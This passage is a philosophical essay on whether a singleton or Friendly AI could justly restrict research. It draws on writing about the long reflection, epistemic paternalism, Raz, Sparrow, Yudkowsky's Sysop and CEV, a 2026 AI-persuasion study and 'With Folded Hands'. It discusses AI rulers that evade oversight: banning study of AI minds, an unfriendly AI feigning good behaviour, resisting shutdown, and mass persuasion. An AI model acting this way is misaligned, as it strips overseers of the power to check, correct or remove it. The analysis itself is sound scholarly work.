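In the essay, MacAskill responds to people who think that, short of extinction, the effects of today's choices will fade. He thinks some effects may last even if nobody intends them to. For example, the first groups to settle other star systems might keep them indefinitely if defending a system turns out to be much easier than attacking it.

If he is right, AI would make a guarantee of free inquiry more reliable, because no dictator could quietly reinterpret it. But AI would also make a bad guarantee almost impossible to remove, which is a reason to include an exit like the German one. The exit could require, for example, several votes spread over twenty years, so that people could amend the rules after a lasting change of mind but could not end free inquiry in a brief panic.

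### Free inquiry during a long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed that humanity should delay its irreversible choices. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes people first making the world safe from existential catastrophe, then spending a long time considering what kind of future would be best, a period called the "long reflection". Ordinary life would go on, and people other than philosophers would take part in the thinking, but nobody would do anything irreversible, such as permanently redesigning human nature.

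The idea requires control over what people do, because someone must prevent a catastrophe in the meantime and stop any group from making an irreversible choice on its own. A singleton could do both, though strong agreements between states might also be enough.

It also requires free inquiry, because its purpose is to discover whether people's present values are mistaken. If the authorities shaped the discussion, they might only hear their own opinions repeated. Suppose 46 percent of people favor making the world government permanent, and a new textbook persuades 8 percent of the rest, the median rate that Cantoni and colleagues found. Support would rise to just over 50 percent, and the vote would appear to express humanity's considered judgment even though the textbook had created the majority.

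The two requirements are compatible for most subjects. Studying ethics, history or economics doesn't require a dangerous laboratory, so the authorities could leave these subjects unrestricted while licensing work on deadly germs. People could argue for any irreversible change as long as they did not carry it out.

People cannot judge whether they still need a world government without knowing how dangerous the forbidden research is, but that information is secret, and the officials who have it may also want to keep their jobs. The authorities could publish how many attacks they had prevented and how they caught the attackers, while withholding instructions for carrying out such attacks. Independent scientists with access to the secrets could check the figures. This would not satisfy everyone, but voters would not have to rely solely on the government's word.

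Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in the title of a 2021 blog post. He objects that a government strong enough to block every big change, everywhere and for a long time, would be a great danger. It might also never end the reflection. Anyone who liked things as they were could ask for more time to think, and after a few centuries most people might have no experience of anything else.

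A deadline would help with this, but it could also force people to make a permanent choice before they were ready. It would be better to make as few permanent choices as possible, and to let some regions try a reversible change first. Settling distant stars can't be tested this way, because a ship travelling at close to the speed of light is very hard to call back.

### Weighing a lasting mistake against a fatal discovery

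Most mistaken bans would do far less harm than the disaster Bostrom fears. Suppose a ban delays a medicine that would save 1,000 lives a year, and nobody notices the mistake for a century. 100,000 people die because of it. A discovery with one chance in 10,000 of killing 1.2 billion people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, has an expected death toll of 120,000. A singleton that removed even a 1 percent risk of such a disaster could make quite a few mistakes the size of the medicine ban and still be worth having, provided it made no larger ones.

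The comparison changes if the mistake could last as long as civilization. Caplan writes that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. The earlier example was a singleton that halves the risk from research over a thousand years. Under Caplan's estimate of 25 percent, someone who considers lasting tyranny and extinction equally bad should want that singleton only if open research carries a risk of more than about 0.6 percent each decade.

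Nobody knows whether the real risk is above or below that. Civilization has survived the eight decades since Hiroshima, but the chance of surviving that long would be 92 percent if the risk were 1 percent per decade and 99 percent if it were 0.1 percent. The record is consistent with both, yet there is a case for the singleton at the higher risk and a strong case against it at the lower one.

Caplan's 25 percent estimate also covers world governments of every sort, and the risk would depend on what the government restricted. Voters lose little of what they need to judge their rulers when a government hides the recipe for a germ weapon, but they lose much more when it controls schoolbooks, watches what people read or bans a whole field of science. These stronger restrictions are justified only if they prevent a correspondingly larger danger, and textbooks that raise trust in officials don't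 stop an attacker.

Restriction can also cause the kind of disaster it is supposed to prevent. By 1983, Soviet engineers had found that lowering the control rods into one type of nuclear reactor, which should shut it down, could briefly increase its power. The operators at Chernobyl did not know this when they pressed the emergency shutdown button in April 1986. After the explosion, the Soviet government told the world nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation and Sweden asked where it had come from.

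Under a singleton, there would be no other country to detect a nuclear accident and ask about it, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. The singleton would therefore need people within it who could raise the alarm without permission. It could give every region the right to measure radiation and disease and to publish the results at once. Those measurements would help an attacker very little, and the central government could not keep an accident secret for long.

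## Whether a wiser ruler changes the answer

Letting every region publish its own radiation readings protects people from a government that makes mistakes or hides them. A ruler that did neither would need less watching. Suppose the singleton were a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a very capable AI designed to benefit humanity, and were reliably right about which discoveries are dangerous. Mill's and Popper's arguments would then be much weaker, because they depend on the censor being fallible, and the remaining objections would have to be about something other than mistakes.

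### Evidence that jurors never hear

In "Epistemic Paternalism" (1991), the philosopher Alvin Goldman thought judges could be right to keep hearsay or a defendant's past crimes from a jury, and compared them to parents who hide dangerous toys from children. Judges who do this break a seemingly obvious rule that Goldman considered, that whoever controls the evidence should give a person making up her mind everything relevant he can easily provide. According to *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Value*, the official reasons for several of the American Federal Rules of Evidence are explicitly about getting jurors to the truth.

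Suppose the other evidence makes the chance of a defendant's guilt 50 percent, and a past conviction ought to double the odds. Jurors who weighed the conviction properly would put the chance of guilt at 67 percent. If they instead multiply the odds by 20, they will put the chance at 95 percent. If they never hear of the conviction, they will stay at 50 percent, which is closer to the right answer.

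But 50 percent is still wrong, and it would be better to tell the jurors about the conviction and teach them how much it matters. Jeremy Bentham recommended roughly this in 1827. He wanted courts to hear nearly all relevant evidence, with instructions on how to use it, and many of his critics accept that this would be the best policy for an ideal jury (Ehrenberg 2015, *Less Evidence, Better Knowledge*). A superintelligent AI should be a much better teacher than a judge, so it would have less reason to hide evidence that people tend to misread. It might still hide a recipe for nerve gas, because teaching people to weigh evidence doesn't make the recipe safer.

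Jurors' ignorance is also limited to one trial, the lawyers on both sides usually know what the judge has excluded, and they can appeal. Pritchard points out in *Law* that some of the rules work against finding the truth, because they are also meant to protect innocent people from conviction. Rules that protect a defendant against the state are a poor precedent for letting a state withhold evidence from everyone.

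### Whether everyone ends up better informed

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends a wider range of interference in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013). He argues that people overestimate their own judgment, so they often refuse help that would improve it. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, gives the example of a health department that makes doctors use statistical models for diagnosis because they might otherwise trust their own skill too much. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts such interference only if the evidence makes it highly likely that everyone affected will end up with better beliefs than under any relevant alternative.

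An AI that could predict how each person would respond to a fact might meet this burden more often than a health department. But most of the restrictions a singleton would want for safety can't meet it. If the AI hides the finding that the frog fungus can infect other animals, the biologist's colleagues will keep believing that it can't. The secrecy may save lives, but that is a different justification from the one Ahlstrom-Vij offers.

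Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, asks why better beliefs should justify interference. If they matter because they improve people's lives, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism. If they matter for their own sake, it is unclear why they should outweigh a person's wish to inquire as she likes.

Hiding one fact can also distort people's reasoning about other facts. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, argues that this makes paternalism very hard to justify, because the paternalist would need an exceptionally strong epistemic position, which is rarely achievable. Suppose a vet doesn't know that the fungus can infect cattle. When a herd falls ill, she may blame the water and persuade the farmer to close a good well. A superintelligence might foresee this and tell her that the water is clean. She would then wonder what else could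 have made the cattle ill, and the AI would have to mislead her again or let her find out about the fungus.

### Obeying someone who knows better

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate over someone if following its orders helps her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than relying on her own judgment would. A biologist, for example, already has a reason not to start an epidemic. If the AI can predict which experiments would start one and she can't, she will act on that reason better by obeying the AI.

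The test gives different results for different people. Raz says an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, because she knows at least as much as the officials. Nobody would know as much as a superintelligence, so its authority could extend to almost every subject.

Raz also thinks that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing a friend is plausibly one of them, and so is choosing what to spend one's life studying, at least when a bad choice would harm nobody else. This exception would protect a student who wants to pursue a hopeless theory of prime numbers, but it would protect someone who wants to make a germ more contagious much less.

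Even where Raz's test favors the AI, it supports an open order much better than a secret restriction. The biologist can comply with her own reasons by following the order "Do not alter this fungus." If the AI quietly removes the subject from every library, she has no order to follow. A Friendly AI that passed the test could therefore claim the authority to issue a short list of bans, but the test wouldn't justify the kind of concealment that dath ilan's Keepers practice.

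### A kind master

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that people would be unfree under a superintelligent AI even if it always treated them well. Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in her choices without having to take account of her interests and opinions, even if it never interferes.

Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered only for people's good would be a benevolent dictator. In his view, people under a ruler's power are free only if they can contest its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. He sees more merit in an AI that asks people what they want and carries it out, as a civil service does for a parliament, but nobody could make such an AI start listening again if it stopped.

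The AI's designers might try to guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case pushes intuitions about freedom to their limits, but he still thinks people would be free only if the AI were unable to act against them, whatever it wanted. He doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence with such limits, and warns that if its designers fixed its motives permanently, its idea of people's interests might come to differ from people's own.

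On this view, even if the AI let the biologist study everything, she would still be studying only with its permission. Sparrow expects people to pander to such a ruler, and the biologist might well choose her questions with its approval in mind.

His argument is less decisive when other people are also dangerous. In Bostrom's story about easy nukes, anyone with a battery and some glass can kill the biologist without considering her interests. An AI that prevented this would leave her with one potential master instead of millions. Sparrow could reply that a democratic state can restrain her neighbors and still answer to her, which is a better arrangement if the state is strong enough. He concedes that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks they should regard the prospect as a threat.

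He himself proposes halting research that might lead to superintelligence, so he isn't opposed to closing a field of science. His concern is whether the people living under a restriction can remove whoever imposes it. He could therefore accept a ban from an elected government, but by the same standard he would have to reject that ban if it came from an AI, even a perfectly benevolent one.

### Telling a friendly ruler from an unfriendly one

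The case for obeying a Friendly AI also assumes that people can tell it is friendly. Patients can judge a surgeon without knowing how to operate, because they can compare her survival rates with those of other surgeons. A singleton has no rivals to compare it with, and its restrictions may remove the other evidence people could use to judge it.

Suppose the AI forbids research on how AI minds work, on the ground that somebody might use the results to build a dangerous rival. A friendly AI might do this, and an unfriendly one certainly would, since the research could expose it. If a friendly AI had a 50 percent chance of imposing the ban, a citizen who was 80 percent sure the AI was friendly before the ban should be only about 67 percent sure after it. Years of good treatment might not restore her confidence, because an unfriendly AI waiting for a better moment to act would treat her well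 too. And if the ban were secret, she wouldn't know she had reason to revise her opinion.

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard found a related difficulty in Yudkowsky's early plans. Those plans defined friendliness by facts about human minds that only a superintelligence could work out. Until the AI became one, its programmers would decide what it learned to value. Hibbard expected wealthy companies and governments to own the most powerful AIs and fill in the definition's vague terms to suit themselves. He wanted a strong public movement to demand regulation, and a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

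Such an agency could do most of its good before the AI took power. Afterward it could be useful only if its inspectors were free to study AI minds, the subject an unfriendly AI would most want to forbid. Raz later added that people must be able to know whether an authority meets his conditions. An AI that banned everyone from studying AI minds would therefore weaken its own claim to obedience, even if it were friendly.

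### Why people's agreement may prove little

The AI could ask its citizens whether they accept its restrictions, but it could also influence their answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 participants on how well current AI systems persuade people. In the first experiment, participants in Britain each rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

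The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the policies themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than that. Across the first two experiments, 48 percent of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

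Suppose 30 percent of citizens support a ban on some subject, and everyone who opposes it has one such conversation. If the supporters all keep their view, human persuaders would raise support to between 47 and 54 percent, and an AI would raise it to 64 percent.

The AI's advantage came largely from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of practice with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The AI still won, but when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasiveness correlated closely with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and less closely with the number of accurate ones. Someone who agrees after talking to an AI may therefore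 have heard more claims without hearing better ones.

These effects mostly faded. In a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a ruler could hold the vote soon after the conversations, or continue them.

The AI systems in the experiments had instructions to persuade, whereas a Friendly AI might refuse to campaign. Persuasion isn't necessarily deception, and some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons, but a vote can't show whether people were deceived or had good reasons. Citizens could ask that the AI argue only at human speed, or that a second AI argue the other side. But an AI singleton would supply both debaters, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever supplies persuasive AI can tilt a debate by deciding which positions it will and won't argue for.

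### The Sysop

Yudkowsky has described two ways for a Friendly AI to use its power, and they would treat the biologist quite differently. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a "Sysop", a superintelligence that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could do nearly anything they liked with their share of it. If someone tried to turn his own property into a laser aimed at your house, he would get the equivalent of an "illegal operation" message and nothing would happen.

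Yudkowsky thought something like the Sysop was probably necessary because, if separate communities each had their own superintelligence, one of the superintelligences would sooner or later attack the others. If their defenses were perfect, a cruel ruling class could torture trillions of victims behind them and nobody could intervene. He left the choice to the AI and accepted that it should reject the Sysop if, for example, no single entity could be trusted with so much power.

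A Sysop would have little need to keep knowledge from anyone. It would let the biologist learn how to make her fungus deadly, publish the method and teach it to children, because it would block anybody who tried to release the fungus on people who hadn't agreed to the risk. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would similarly let people learn and stop them from doing harm, but its officers would have to guess what she intends and arrive in time. A Sysop could wait and stop only the harmful step, so it would rarely have to interrupt an innocent experiment.

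The Sysop would still prohibit some research. Yudkowsky says it would stop people from creating an AI that can suffer and then abusing it, even on a home computer. A psychologist who wanted to study despair by creating a despairing mind would have to find another method. The Sysop would also refuse to give anyone more than a fair share of the solar system, so a physicist who needed an enormous particle accelerator would have to persuade other people to contribute.

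The hardest case is research into how to disable the Sysop. Using such a method could expose everyone to attack, so the Sysop would presumably block it. But people would want to know the method in case the Sysop turned out to be unfriendly. The Sysop could let them study the theory, as it lets them study poisons, but they would still have no power to use it. Sparrow would therefore count them as dominated, however much they were free to read.

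### Acting on what people would want

Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a different starting point in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would have wanted his volition. Under the proposal, an AI would estimate what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed, and might replace itself if people would want that under those conditions.

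A person's volition can be close to her present views or far from them. At a short distance, she would readily agree with it if someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should stay at a short distance. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should defer to the friend. But Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to a superintelligence.

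Suppose the biologist asks for a forbidden paper. The AI predicts that if she had read it, she would wish she hadn't, because its contents are so easy to misuse. With Fred, the AI could open both boxes and let him look. But an explanation that would convince the biologist might contain the information she would wish to avoid. She would have to take the AI's word for what a better-informed version of herself would say.

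Learning also changes what people want to learn. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a simulated grid of cells will eventually go blank. It is hard to say which of the scientist's questions the hunter-gatherer "really" wants answered. Similarly, a version of the biologist who already knew everything about the fungus might be bored by it, but that would be a bad reason to stop her from studying it now.

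The AI would also consult more people than the biologist. Yudkowsky suggested that preventing something should take less agreement than making it happen, and that humanity's distant future selves should have a strong power to say "Wait! Stop!" Before finishing the essay, he decided that this rule belonged in a later stage, not in the AI's starting design. If the AI adopted the rule, banning a dangerous subject would take less agreement than ordering the study of a safe one.

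Those future selves might also object to ignorance. Yudkowsky includes not knowing the basic laws of physics in his list of normal practices that later generations might regard as crimes against humanity. He also hoped people would choose a few background rules that everyone could learn, an idea that reappears in *Free to Optimize*. The biologist might be as free under such rules as under the Sysop.

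She would have no guarantee of this. One questioner worried that Yudkowsky's plan could let the majority coerce individuals. Yudkowsky agreed that it could, but refused to write a bill of rights into the starting design because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He expected humanity's volition to add a bill of rights later. A right to investigate would therefore exist only if the AI concluded that enough people would want it.

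Yudkowsky considered having a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome before the AI took irrevocable control. The judge would report only yes or no. He was wary of letting the judge reject an outcome merely for being strange, since many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, including some of its moral progress. But a public that hears only "yes" has to trust the judge as well as the AI, and can't repeat the check later.

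He also thought the AI shouldn't argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. An AI that kept quiet couldn't talk the biologist into accepting its ban, which would remove the danger that Hackenburg's experiments reveal, but she would also have no reasons to examine. A sensible compromise would be for the AI to explain a ban, briefly and at human speed, when someone asks about it, and otherwise to leave people alone.

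### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) describes machines that restrict research for people's own good. An inventor named Sledge discovers a new branch of physics, and others turn it into weapons that destroy his planet's civilization. To prevent another war, he builds the humanoids, robots whose rule is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They spread from world to world, do all the work, and won't let anyone drive a car or handle a sharp kitchen knife. They forbid science because laboratories might produce something dangerous.

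The humanoids are right about the danger, since Sledge's own research led to the deaths of nearly everyone he knew. Showing that they sometimes misjudge a risk would therefore not explain what is wrong with them. Yudkowsky mentions the story as an example of machines whose goal is to protect life and prevent distress, but leaves out other things people love, such as liberty. If that is the problem, a better goal would fix it. A Sysop would give people back their cars and knives as long as they endangered only themselves or those who had agreed, and it would reopen the laboratories but block the weapons. An AI that followed humanity's extrapolated volition would have to take into account people's wish to run their own lives, so it probably would not close every laboratory either.

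Giving the machines a better goal would not let anyone remove them from power. Sledge knows more about the humanoids than anyone, concludes that he made a terrible mistake, and secretly builds a device to shut them down, but it fails. A Sysop might be just as hard to shut down if its builders had made a subtler mistake than Sledge did. A ruler that let people investigate freely would still be much better than the humanoids, but that freedom would not make the ruler answerable to the people.

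After Sledge's attempt, the humanoids operate on his brain. He wakes up cheerful and believes that his memory of inventing them was a delusion caused by a tumor. His friend Underhill sees this and assures the machines that he is perfectly happy. If the humanoids then asked the two men whether they approved of the ban on science, both would say yes, Sledge because of the surgery and Underhill because he was afraid of it.
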